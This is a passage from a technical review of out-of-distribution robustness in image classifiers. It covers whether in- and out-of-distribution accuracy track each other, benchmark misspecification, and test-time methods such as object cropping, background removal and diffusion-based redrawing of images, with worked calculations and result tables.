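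The derivation also implies two ways the trend could break. If pretraining data contain information about $\Delta$, a model can rise above the line. If the noise changes shape as well as size, there is no longer a single slope. Miller and colleagues tested the second prediction by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. $R^2$ was 0.44 with equal noise in every direction and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images. This supports one part of the theory reasonably well, but nobody knows whether the change from one camera site to another resembles a random direction.

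### Do benchmarks with the trend test the wrong thing?

If better ID accuracy reliably brings better OOD accuracy, features that help on familiar images seem to help on new ones too. Many researchers therefore concluded that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that the popular benchmarks are misspecified because they lack the shifts in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test.

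They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition. In the test domain, the link between the non-causal features and the label must reverse, or its signal must become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

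A small calculation shows what "sufficiently" means. Suppose an animal's shape gives the right label for 75% of images everywhere, and the background gives it for 90% of familiar images and $b$% of new ones. A classifier that follows the background on a fraction $w$ of images, and the shape on the rest, has

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}=75+15w,\qquad \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}=75+(b-75)w.$$

If $b$ is 80, relying more on the background raises both accuracies, even though the background has become less reliable. The shortcut lowers accuracy in the new domain only when $b$ falls below 75, the reliability of the shape. A benchmark with $b=80$ would therefore give higher scores to classifiers that rely more on the background, the shortcut it was meant to detect.

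Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed and *WILDS* and found that most still show the trend. FMoW, PACS with sketches held out, and Terra Incognita with its usual camera held out all fail their standard. Later measurements put the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy for the last two at 0.81 and 0.89. Colored MNIST passes because its colours reverse. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical case where the distinction matters. A network trained to detect collapsed lungs learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert only after the diagnosis. That network would score well on a test set in which most patients with a collapsed lung already had a tube.

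A benchmark that shows the trend can still contain a harmful shortcut. Background-or-shape calculations like the one above assume that classifiers differ only in how much they use the background, but real classifiers also differ in how well they recognize shapes.

Suppose a weak classifier uses only shape and gets 60% in both domains, while a strong one recognizes 90% of shapes but follows the background half the time, with $b=60$. The strong one gets 90% on familiar images and 75% on new ones. The trend is still positive, even though the shortcut lowers the strong classifier's accuracy on new images by 15 points. Scores can therefore fall close to a line even when spurious features do real harm. It is more defensible to criticize such a benchmark for making the harm hard to see, because general skill accounts for nearly all the differences between models.

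Stanford HAI reports that the researchers recommend giving priority to benchmarks without the trend. That makes sense for testing a method against spurious correlations, but the lack of a trend doesn't prove that a benchmark is well designed. Miller and colleagues suspect that Camelyon17 scores scatter partly because many of its images come from the same slides and resemble each other, which leaves fewer independent test cases than images. A biologist choosing a camera-trap classifier needs a test set that resembles the new cameras' images, whether or not scores on it follow the trend.

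The trend also depends on which models someone plots. Teney and colleagues took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds, then retrained the last layer of each for one to ten epochs, using ten seeds. Within nearly every network, more epochs gave slightly higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy and lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. This inverse pattern vanished when they pooled the ten networks and kept only the tenth epoch. The points then formed a vertical line, because OOD accuracy varied while ID accuracy barely changed. The inverse pattern became much clearer when they trained a further 24,000 classifiers with a penalty that pushes them to use different features. They also tested five more datasets and found inverse patterns on four, including Waterbirds.

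In such cases, training-domain validation picks a checkpoint past the point of highest OOD accuracy, and readers can't see the trade-off if a study reports only the selected checkpoints. Plotting both accuracies for every saved checkpoint would show it with little extra work, though choosing a checkpoint from that plot would be oracle selection.

### Subsets where better classifiers do worse

Even where the whole test set shows a rising trend, part of it may show a falling one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such parts with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test images each one got right. Then they looked for the $S$ images on which OOD accuracy correlates most negatively with ID accuracy. Trying every subset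 is impossible, so they gave each image $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and minimized

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

by gradient descent, with both accuracies on the probit scale. The second term keeps the subset near the chosen size.

The table lists the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Test domain | Images | Largest subset | Share |
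|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, one camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The paper's statement that these subsets sometimes exceed half of the test set is true of only one of the image datasets, the chest X-rays. The correlation there was 0.86 on all the images and −0.60 on the selected 55,000.

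A search through thousands of images will find some pattern by chance, so the subsets might be flukes. To guard against this, the researchers chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. On the X-rays, the result was weaker but still held when the two groups had different architectures, such as ResNets in one and transformers in the other. Random subsets kept the positive trend. Chance disagreements between individual models therefore can't explain the finding, and classifiers of this kind do get certain images wrong more often as they improve on familiar data.

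Selecting the images after the fact limits what this result shows, because wrong labels would produce the same pattern. If someone has labelled a picture of a dog "horse", better classifiers will more often answer "dog" and be marked wrong. The researchers argue that label noise isn't the whole explanation, because the most frequently misclassified images have a correlation near zero. That control is weaker than it looks, because if nearly every model gets an image wrong, its score barely varies between models and can't correlate strongly with anything. A better control would be to run the same search on held-out images from the training domains. Finding subsets of similar size there would suggest ambiguous images or bad labels rather than a failure to generalize.

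The shares in the table also aren't estimates of how many images are affected by spurious correlations. A correlation measures a trend's direction and how closely the points follow it, but not its steepness, so accuracy that falls by one point from the worst model to the best can have the same correlation as accuracy that falls by thirty. A large subset can also include many images where the models hardly differ, alongside those where better models do worse.

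The finding is most useful when the selected images have something in common that a person can check. In Terra Incognita, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the others include centred bobcats in daylight. Among the X-rays, 68% of the selected images showed a condition listed as "Pleural Other", compared with 61% overall, and the proportion of healthy patients was almost the same. A language model's descriptions for other datasets are much less convincing, and those for the PACS sketches included "extreme weather conditions". The researchers acknowledge that this approach didn't give reliable results.

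An evaluator could use OODSelect on half of the test images, guess what the selected ones share, and test the guess on the other half. The guess might be, for example, that better classifiers do worse on infrared pictures. Zero-shot models would need their own search, since their accuracy on the selected subsets still rose with ID accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. The overall trend is "often" an artifact of aggregation according to the preprint's abstract, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote in the abstract published at NeurIPS that it "can be" one, which is the wording the evidence supports.

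### When label noise reverses the trend

Wrong labels in the training data can reverse the tendency of OOD accuracy to rise with ID accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on a version of Colored MNIST until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. They then tested the networks on correctly labelled images whose colour was less strongly linked to class. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose when many were wrong.

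They repeated this on FMoW satellite images, choosing training images so that region and label were correlated, then corrupting labels with probability 0.5. Across more than 400 fine-tuned networks, the trend was negative for those that fitted all the noisy labels. It was positive without the noise, and weakly positive for networks that couldn't memorize all the noisy labels because training stopped early or they were too small or too regularized. So the reversal needs a spurious correlation, wrong labels, and a network that memorizes those labels.

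Their explanation is that a network can't fit a wrong label using features that really determine the class, so it puts weight on irrelevant ones. Suppose it uses $k$ irrelevant features, each with a weight of at least $\tau$, and the shift acts against those weights with an average strength of at least $\gamma$. The shift then lowers the score of a correctly classified image by at least $\tau\gamma k$ on average. If that exceeds the image's original margin, the prediction will probably change. The same weights cause few errors on familiar images, so ID accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. More data can make the problem worse, because at a fixed noise rate a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize.

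Most evaluators will face far less label noise than in the FMoW result, where half the labels were wrong, so it shows an outcome that is possible but uncommon. It is also consistent with *Understanding Domain Generalization*, in which noise-resistant methods failed on real images. Anyone who trains on cheaply collected labels should still compare an early checkpoint with the final one on a held-out training domain.

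### Predicting OOD accuracy without labels

If the trend were dependable, we could estimate a classifier's accuracy on a new domain without labelled images from it. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. It gave each method unlabelled test images and measured how well the method's scores ranked the models by actual accuracy, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

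Average thresholded confidence and agreement are two ways to predict accuracy on new images without labels for them. The first uses labelled familiar images to choose a confidence threshold, then takes the share of new images above that threshold as the predicted accuracy. The second measures how often two models give the same answer. The rate of agreement on new data often follows a line when plotted against the rate on familiar data, much as accuracy does, so the agreement line can be used to estimate the accuracy line.

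| Test set | Agreement | Thresholded confidence | Average of ten methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, artificial corruptions | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| NICO++ | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Office-Home | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| ObjectNet | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| PACS | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that most current methods do well on corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. This describes the average method fairly, but not agreement, whose correlation is above 0.9 on every natural shift in the table. The averages are also too low, because one method has strongly negative correlations throughout and its scores probably run in the opposite direction. Without that method, the average rises to 0.92 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.57 on ImageNet-R, so the contrast remains. One exception is a corrupted set of small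 ImageNet pictures, where the ten methods average only 0.47. They average no higher than that on iWildCam, Camelyon17, Terra Incognita or VLCS.

Ranking models well on ImageNetV2 is weak evidence that a score is useful, because ranking them by ImageNet accuracy would work almost as well. Predictions would be most valuable on datasets like Camelyon17, where ID accuracy is a poor guide, but the linear trend that some methods rely on is weakest there. Predictions could also rank models correctly while all being 20 points too high. Labelling 400 random images from the new domain would give the accuracy of a 70% classifier to within about 4.5 points, without assuming any trend.

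## Cropping the test image or removing its background

A classifier can score well on familiar images by relying on an object's surroundings, which often change in a new domain. Cropping to the animal helped in Beery and colleagues' camera-trap tests, but the researchers had also cropped the training images. An input-level method has to work with an already trained classifier, which usually learned from whole photographs.

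### How much classifiers use the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated objects in ImageNet photographs from their backgrounds to test how much each helps a classifier. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and kept photographs with a single annotated object. They cut out each object with a segmentation algorithm and removed the bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. They then made some images by pasting the object onto another background and others by deleting the object. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs of the nine classes, for which guessing would give 11.1%.

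| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.3 |
| Object on a background from another image of its class | 89.9 |
| Object on black | 84.1 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6 |
| Object on a background from one fixed wrong class | 71.2 |
| Object blacked out, outline still visible | 55.8 |
| Object's box filled with strips of background | 43.6 |

The fairest comparison is between 89.9% and 75.6%, because both sets of images have the same cut-and-paste flaws. The 14.3-point gap measures how much the classifier depends on a background that fits the class. A ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes had a gap of only 6.0 points. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more training images explained much of the difference.

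With the background blacked out, this classifier scored 12 points lower than on the original photographs but 8.5 points higher than on random backgrounds. So removing the background helps if it would have misled the classifier and hurts otherwise.

The study's best-known figure is that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. This is a worst case, because the study could try many backgrounds from its 4,050-image test set for each object. The most misleading insect background made the classifier label 52% of the objects from other classes as insects. In unmodified photographs, the background misled a similar classifier only about 3% of the time.

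### What the best crop could achieve

Cropping enlarges the object and removes most of the background without leaving a black area that the classifier has never seen. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured how much a classifier could gain if someone always chose the right crop. They resized each image to 36 sizes without warping it, with the shorter side ranging from 10 to 1,024 pixels. They then divided each resized image into a three-by-three grid and cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels around the centre of each cell, padding with black where the image was too small. This gave 324 versions of every image.

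An image counted as correct if the classifier got at least one of its 324 versions right. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet (ViT-B/32), the table compares this upper bound on accuracy with two rules that don't need the label. One takes the most confident prediction among the zoomed-in crops, and the other averages the predictions over those crops.

| Test set | Standard crop | Best of 324 | Most confident zoom | Average of zooms |
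|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.8 | 97.2 | 74.4 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 9.6 | 78.0 | 24.7 | 14.3 |
| ObjectNet | 30.9 | 79.3 | 32.9 | 33.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 41.3 | 75.6 | 39.9 | 40.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 26.8 | 56.0 | 19.7 | 20.9 |

The upper bound is generous because ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, so 324 guesses could cover all of them. It still shows that most images have a suitable crop. Finding that crop without the label is much harder, and the two simple rules recover only a small part of the possible gain. They lower accuracy on drawings, probably because zooming in on a sketch cuts off the overall shape and leaves little texture to use instead.

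Taesiri and colleagues also computed a ResNet-50's upper bound separately for each of the nine crop positions. The centre beat the worst position by about 25 points on ImageNet-A and 23 on ObjectNet, compared with one to five points on the other test sets. Enlarging each ImageNet-A image and keeping its centre raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. They warn that progress on these two benchmarks may come from learning to zoom to the centre, although the benchmarks are supposed to test unusual forms and poses.

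ImageNet-A results exaggerate the effect of cropping for a ResNet-50, because the dataset was built from images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The network's score starts near zero, so it can hardly fall, and almost any change to the crop will raise it.

Zooming to the centre raised the accuracy of every ImageNet-trained network in the study on both test sets, but CLIP was most accurate at the standard scale, and zooming in or out made it worse. The researchers suggest that CLIP may already zoom internally, or that it may need some background to recognize an object.

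A person who knows the label can also crop the image by hand. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, drew boxes around the labelled objects in 18,574 ObjectNet pictures. Giving networks only the boxed region instead of the whole picture raised accuracy by about 20 to 30 points when he ran both tests with his own code. The gain over the original ObjectNet results was 10 to 15 points, because those baselines were higher. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Accuracy was still far below that on ImageNet, so clutter explains only part of ObjectNet's difficulty.

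### Letting a detector find the object

A practical method needs a detector to draw the box. Saranrittichai, Munoz and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping*, start with CLIP's five most likely classes for the whole image. They ask a detector, OWL-ViT, to find an object of each class, and keep the box with the highest score. If the box has width $w_b$ and the image has width $w$, they enlarge the box to

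$$w_b+\alpha(w-w_b),\qquad \alpha=0.2,$$

because a tight crop usually does worse. CLIP then chooses among the same five classes using the crop.

With a small CLIP model, cropping around the detected object made no difference to accuracy on 12,419 ImageNet photographs (63.6% both times). On the 2,334 photographs where the object filled at most a fifth of the image, it raised accuracy from 52.8% to 55.2%. Averaging over eleven margins around the object, from the tight box to the whole image, raised it to 56.0%. Averaging over random crops that kept at least 90% of the image's width reached 53.5% without a detector, so the detector accounts for most of the gain. When Saranrittichai and colleagues gave CLIP ten slightly different crops of each image, its prediction stayed the same for only about 60% of images.

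Guided cropping can't correct an error if the right class is missing from CLIP's top five predictions. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, avoid this limitation with a class-agnostic detector, which is designed to detect objects of any kind. Their method, RCOR, has four steps.

1. The detector OWLv2 proposes boxes and gives each an objectness score $w_k$, which is high when the region looks like one complete object. RCOR keeps the highest-scoring box and any others above 0.2.
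2. The classifier labels each crop. Its prediction for crop $k$ is $\hat y_k$, with confidence $p_k$.
3. RCOR picks the crop with the highest product of objectness and confidence:

$$\hat k=\arg\max_k\ w_kp_k.$$

4. The classifier also labels the full image, predicting $\hat y_F$ with confidence $p_F$. Let $w_1$ be the highest objectness score in the image. RCOR answers $\hat y_F$ unless the chosen crop has the larger product:

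$$w_1p_F<w_{\hat k}p_{\hat k}.$$

If it does, RCOR answers with the crop's label.

Take a photograph of a banana beside a toaster, with the label "banana". The numbers are invented.

| Input | Objectness | Prediction | Confidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the toaster | 0.50 | toaster | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| Box around the banana | 0.40 | banana | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| Box around part of a handle | 0.25 | ladle | 0.95 | 0.238 |
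| Full image | 0.50 (borrowed) | toaster | 0.60 | 0.300 |

The banana crop's product, 0.36, is the highest of the three crops and exceeds the full image's 0.30, so RCOR predicts "banana". Choosing by confidence alone would have given "ladle". If the classifier had been 80% confident in "toaster" on the full image, that product would have been 0.40 and RCOR would have wrongly predicted "toaster".

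If the chosen crop is also the most object-like one, $w_1$ cancels and the rule picks the more confident prediction. Otherwise the rule favours the full image, because the crop needs a confidence above $p_Fw_1/w_{\hat k}$. Since confidence cannot exceed 1, a crop with half the top objectness can never override a full-image prediction with more than 50% confidence. This protects the classifier from stray boxes, but it also makes errors hard to correct when the background has made the classifier confidently wrong.

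### Scores with and without the crop

Janouskova and colleagues tested RCOR on SigLIP2 and on ConvNeXt, a small modern convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They did not retrain either model for these scores. Each model had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, even on test sets with fewer classes. "Crop" means the chosen crop alone, and "both" means the full RCOR rule. The two CounterAnimal rows give scores for animals on common and rare backgrounds.

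| Test set | ConvNeXt, full image | Centre crop | Crop | Both | SigLIP2, full image | Crop | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.9 | 82.2 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 71.0 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 76.2 | 71.9 | 76.8 |
| CounterAnimal, common | 87.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 92.6 |
| CounterAnimal, rare | 71.6 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
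| ImageNet-A | 10.4 | 13.8 | 30.0 | 25.6 | 60.9 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.7 | 37.5 | 39.3 | 37.9 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.9 | 33.7 | 36.5 | 36.8 | 85.6 | 81.7 | 86.1 |

For ConvNeXt on ObjectNet, the chosen crop scores 13.6 points higher than the full image. But the full-image baseline omits the centre crop that ImageNet classifiers normally use, which reaches 37.5% on its own. Compared with the centre crop, the detector adds less than two points and the full rule adds 0.3. ObjectNet's phone photographs are tall and narrow, and the standard centre crop keeps only about 43% of the area of a 9:16 picture, so it already removes much of the clutter. On rare animal backgrounds, the chosen crop beats the centre crop by about one point. The detector makes a large difference only on ImageNet-A, where it gains 16 points over the centre crop.

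With SigLIP2, crops alone lower accuracy on ImageNet, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, and combining them with the full image recovers the loss. The ObjectNet loss comes at least partly from choosing the wrong box. Choosing the box with the highest objectness instead raised SigLIP2's crop-only accuracy on ObjectNet to 63.7%, above its full-image score, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy to 75.0%.

Some of the gain from combining predictions may not come from localization. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that averaging several views of an image, or choosing among them, tends to help by itself. In the zoom study, averaging ten standard crops raised the vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 points without a detector, while RCOR raised ConvNeXt's by 1.0 point over the full image. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but a control that combined the full image with a centre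 crop would make RCOR's results easier to interpret.

With the same CLIP network, RCOR gained 9.6 points on ImageNet-A, compared with 2.6 for guided cropping, but only 0.8 points on ImageNet-R, compared with 1.4. RCOR helped EVA-02, a much stronger classifier, less. It raised EVA-02's accuracy from 57.5% to 61.6% on ObjectNet and from 67.1% to 69.5% on ImageNet-A, but lowered it from 90.1% to 89.3% on ImageNet. RCOR also compares well with training methods on Spawrious and Waterbirds.

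### Where removing the background hurts

Hard ImageNet contains 15 ImageNet classes whose objects nearly always appear in the same surroundings. Using only the crops lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy on this dataset from 81.3% to 76.4% and SigLIP2's from 74.4% to 57.3%. The researchers attribute these drops to poor localization by the detector. When they gave the detector the true class, combining the crop with the full image raised ConvNeXt's accuracy to 82.1%.

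Their own results suggest that missing context matters too. With the true-class boxes and no full image, ConvNeXt scored 66.3%, ten points below its score with the ordinary boxes. These better boxes presumably removed more of the surroundings that the network had learned to use. After further training on crops, it reached 80.9% with the same boxes. The scores are all multiples of 1/750, which suggests a test set of 750 images. If so, the 0.8-point gain from combining is about six images.

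The background can help identify fungi, because many species grow on particular wood or soil. On FungiTastic, a dataset of fungus photographs, a ConvNeXt trained on crops averaged 45.0% across species, compared with 47.6% for one trained on full images. Combining the two gave 48.2%. BioCLIP, a CLIP model for plants, animals and fungi, fell from 18.6% to 13.6% with crops alone.

Some of that loss may again come from bad boxes. In another experiment with a larger ConvNeXt, the researchers told the detector to look for "a mushroom", and crops did slightly better than full images, 44.0% against 43.5%. An earlier version of the work, *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024), reports that BioCLIP's score rose from 19% to 38%. The 2025 version describes only a slight improvement from combining crops with full images, so the doubling is not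 safe to rely on.

In medical images, it can be hard to say what counts as background. In *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, Parmar, Saab and colleagues (2022) tested two methods of training a network to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Both methods discourage the network from using anything outside the abnormal area marked by an expert. On four test sets with new hospitals or older patients, one method scored an average of 6.9 AUROC points below ERM, and the other 1.5 points below. AUROC is the chance that the network ranks a random scan with the condition above a random one without it.

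Records of where radiologists looked suggested that the outer parts of both lungs mattered, and a radiologist confirmed this. When Parmar and colleagues enlarged the marked area to cover those parts, the weaker method gained 6.3 points and came within about half a point of ERM. When they also used more training images, the two methods beat ERM by an average of 1.35 points. This is only indirect evidence about cropping, because the researchers changed how they trained the models, not the test images. Cropping a test image to the abnormality would also be difficult, because healthy scans have none and finding one would already require making the diagnosis.

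### Nuisance or evidence?

The argument for removing the background is that the backgrounds associated with a class, such as the rooms where dogs appear, vary between domains. A classifier that relies on them has learned a pattern that may not hold outside its training domains. Removal also seems to reduce accuracy only slightly if the crop is good. Taesiri and colleagues masked everything outside the object's box, and with the best zoom a vision transformer correctly classified 95.5% of ImageNet images, compared with 98.75% when the background was present. By this generous measure, only about 3% of the images needed their background.

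Xiao and colleagues arrive at a much larger figure. For about 35% of images, one of their classifiers was right on the original photograph but wrong when the object appeared on a random background. This probably overstates how often the classifier needed the original background, because even a background from the same class lowered its accuracy from 86.0% to 73.8%. Rough edges and odd combinations of object and background must therefore explain some of the failures. Xiao and colleagues also found that more accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone but less sensitive to a changed background, so a good classifier can use context without depending on it.

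*Exploring Tiny Images* (Parikh, Zitnick and Chen, 2011) found that for both people and machines, the importance of context varies with the quality of the object's appearance, such as the image's resolution. For example, suppose a mushroom's appearance favours species A by 3 to 1, and the forest around it favours species B by 4 to 1. If the two clues are independent for each species, multiplying the odds gives 4 to 3 for B. If a sharper photograph favours A by 99 to 1, the combined odds are 99 to 4 for A, so the forest no longer changes the answer. The forest is useful evidence only if its 4-to-1 odds also hold in the new domain.

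A classifier can sometimes use information about the habitat without using the background pixels. In the fungi experiment with the larger ConvNeXt, Janouskova and colleagues adjusted each prediction by how often the species occurs in the recorded habitat. This added 3.8 points to the full-image classifier and 4.2 to the one trained on crops, which reached 48.2%. With this method, a biologist can see exactly what context the classifier uses and replace the habitat frequencies when moving to a new region.

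Whether to remove the background depends on the task. In chest X-rays, the area around a collapsed lung contains useful signs of disease, but it may also contain a misleading chest tube. Someone who knows the task has to decide which surroundings will still mean the same thing in the new domain. Context can also help locate the object even if it later misleads the classifier. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, 2025) uses the whole image to locate the relevant regions, then classifies the image from those regions alone, though this requires training a new network.

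### Practical choices

OWLv2 is a reasonable detector to start with for images with many kinds of objects. In preliminary tests by Janouskova and colleagues, GroundingDINO tended to detect objects with high confidence whether or not they were present, and CutLER, which learns without labels, did much worse than OWLv2. If every image shows the same kind of thing, a text prompt such as "dog" or "mushroom" is simpler, but text prompts can fail badly on some classes. For the class "hard disk drive", the detector's boxes overlapped boxes drawn by people by 21% on average with a text prompt, and by 81% with example images as the prompt.

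A segmentation mask removes more background than a bounding box. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used Waterbirds, CounterAnimal and similar datasets to test masks that need no further training, and concluded that they help if the method can identify the right object. But a classifier trained on whole photographs may perform poorly when the background is blacked out, so it makes sense to compare masks with plain crops on validation images.

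**Threshold and margin.** RCOR's objectness threshold of 0.2 is untuned, but its exact value shouldn't matter much because the product already penalizes weak boxes. Lowering it mainly adds computation, because the classifier runs once per box. The objectness weight is worth keeping, since removing it lowered ConvNeXt's crop accuracy by 3.1 points on ObjectNet and 2.5 on ImageNet-A, although it raised accuracy by 1.5 points on Hard ImageNet. For CLIP, adding a margin around the box is a sensible precaution.

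**Fusion.** The crop's prediction should be weighed against the full image's unless there is good reason to think the background is misleading. The 2024 version of RCOR also returned the full-image prediction when the detector found nothing or had low confidence. Comparing confidences assumes that they mean the same thing for crops and full images, so Janouskova and colleagues rescaled them where possible. Learned ways of combining the predictions worked less reliably across datasets. For fungi, the researchers used validation images to choose a weight of 1 for the full image instead of $w_1$. Making such a choice on the test domain would be oracle selection.

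**Localization.** Before trusting any gain or loss, an evaluator should check how often the chosen crop contains the labelled object. Suppose a classifier gets 80% on full images, 86% on crops that contain the object and 20% on crops that miss it. If a fraction $q$ of the crops contain the object, accuracy with crops alone is

$$86q+20(1-q),$$

which exceeds 80 only if $q$ is above about 91%. Someone can estimate $q$ by looking at 200 crops from a training domain that the classifier hasn't seen, which gives the answer to within about four points. Combining the crop with the full image lowers the required $q$, because the full image can still win when the detector picks the wrong object.

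## Redrawing the test image to resemble the training data

Cropping removes part of the scene but doesn't change how the object looks. A cropped sketch of a dog is still a sketch, which may be why cropping with a detector raised ConvNeXt's accuracy on ImageNet-R by only about three points. A more drastic way to change the input is to redraw the sketch as something like a photograph, which brings it closer to the classifier's training images without changing the classifier.

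### Adding noise and taking it away

*Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) redraws test images with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. The model was trained only on ImageNet photographs, so it tends to turn noise into ImageNet-like detail. The method, diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), has four steps.

1. **Add noise.** DDA mixes the test image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

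$$x_N=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_N}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_N}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_N$ shrinks as $N$ grows, so a larger $N$ hides more of the original.

2. **Remove the noise.** The diffusion model works backwards from $x_N$ in $N$ steps and fills in the hidden detail with whatever is usual in ImageNet photographs.

3. **Guide the result.** At every step, the model's output implies a guess $\hat x_0$ at the finished image. A filter $\phi$ shrinks an image and enlarges it again, which leaves only the coarse layout. DDA nudges the image in the direction that reduces

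$$\lVert\phi(x_0)-\phi(\hat x_0)\rVert,$$

so that the new image keeps the layout of the old one.

4. **Combine the predictions.** The classifier labels both images. If it gives class $c$ a confidence of $p_c$ on the original and $p_c^g$ on the redrawn image, DDA answers with the class that has the highest average, $\tfrac12(p_c+p_c^g)$.

Adding too little noise leaves the redrawn image looking like the test domain, but adding too much hides what the object is, and the diffusion model may then draw something else. The guidance in step 3 allows more noise before the object becomes unrecognizable.

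Gao and colleagues tested DDA mainly on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage. At the most severe level, DDA raised accuracy from 18.7% to 29.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 45.6% to 49.4% for ConvNeXt-B, a much stronger network. ConvNeXt-B needed step 4 to improve, because it scored only 42.8% on the redrawn images alone. Choosing the more confident of the two predictions worked almost as well as averaging them (49.2%).

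The guidance limits which shifts DDA can undo. Fog and low contrast affect the coarse layout, so the filter preserves them along with the object. The best filter also depends on the type of damage. When the filter shrank images by a factor of eight instead of two, a ResNet-50's accuracy on warped images rose from 22.2% to 41.6%, but its accuracy on images with one type of noise fell from 50.4% to 40.4%.

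These experiments are weak evidence about natural shifts, because all the accuracy figures come from tests on artificial corruptions and added watermarks. For ImageNet-R, Gao and colleagues show some redrawn pictures but give no accuracy figures.

### Extending the method to drawings

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that DDA's guidance mainly suits fine-grained damage such as noise. Their method, generalized diffusion adaptation (GDA), replaces the coarse filter with three goals. The redrawn image should match a text such as "photo-realistic" according to CLIP, each of its patches should still correspond to the same patch of the original, and the classifier should give confident, consistent predictions on 16 randomly altered copies of it. GDA then uses the redrawn image only if the classifier is more certain about it than about the original.

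They tested both methods on natural shifts. The table gives accuracy for four fixed classifiers.

| Classifier | ImageNet-R, original | DDA | GDA | ImageNet-Sketch, original | DDA | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 37.0 | 42.0 | 44.5 | 23.0 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 49.8 | 51.8 | 52.4 | 35.4 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| Swin-T | 43.6 | 42.1 | 47.6 | 29.0 | 27.1 | 35.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72.7 | 70.6 | 76.5 | 50.7 | 44.9 | 55.5 |

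DDA helped in three of the eight cases and hurt in the other five, so its success on corruptions didn't reliably carry over to drawings. GDA helped in all eight, by 2.5 to 7.5 points.

Most of GDA's gain for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R came from steering images towards confident predictions by the classifier. Without this steering, accuracy was 39.4%. This is a little worrying, because the steering also makes wrong predictions more confident. Tsai and colleagues also list separate hyperparameter values for each benchmark, and if they chose these using test labels, the reported gains are overstated. GDA also uses CLIP, which was trained on many drawings, so it draws on information about the test domain that DDA's ImageNet-trained diffusion model mostly lacks.

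GDA took about 3.5 seconds per image, compared with 13.5 for DDA. However, the DDA time is the same one Gao and colleagues had measured on an older graphics card, so the two methods may have run on different hardware.

### Redrawn photographs differ from real ones

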